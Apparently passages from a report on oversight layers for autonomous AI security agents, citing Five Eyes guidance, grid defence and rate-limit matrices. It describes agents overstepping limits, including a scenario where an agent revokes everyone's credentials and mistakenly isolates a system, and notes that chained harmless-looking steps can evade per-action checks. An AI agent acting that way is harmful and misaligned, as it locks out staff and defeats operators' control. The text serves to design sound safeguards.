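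The Five Eyes guidance recommends something similar for agents in general, with a central check of identity and authority for every request. In its example, an agent checked its permissions only at startup and kept relying on those results after an attacker compromised one of its components. The guidance also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

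Cancelling by default has the same drawback for a security tool as halting by default. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes power grids in which a system may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures. No person can authorise that in time, so waiting for approval means not acting. For such cases, the operator would have to authorise a narrow action in advance or give the layer a milder fallback, such as slowing suspicious traffic while it waits.

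Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that a control checking each step separately won't detect it. The proposed layer looks at how critical each target is, so it might still let an agent isolate a control server and then its backup. To prevent that, the layer would need to track the agent's earlier actions, which would make it more complicated and harder to test.

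In SecODD's terms, the layer could check each proposed action against the authorised scope before the agent carries it out, instead of leaving auditors to discover a breach afterwards. This check would have prevented the mass lockout if the scope had excluded revoking everyone's credentials. In the scenario, though, somebody had given the agent that power by mistake, so a layer using the same permissions would have allowed the action. To prevent the mistaken isolation, the layer would have needed the calendar of planned changes that the agent lacked.

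The British firm could use a row in Zeltser's matrix to let the tool disable up to ten staff accounts an hour until the end of March, and a separate program could enforce the limit. Unannounced drills at night would show whether the analyst on call can restore an account within ten minutes. If the analyst can't, the firm should require the tool to get approval before disabling accounts at night, or put a second analyst on call.
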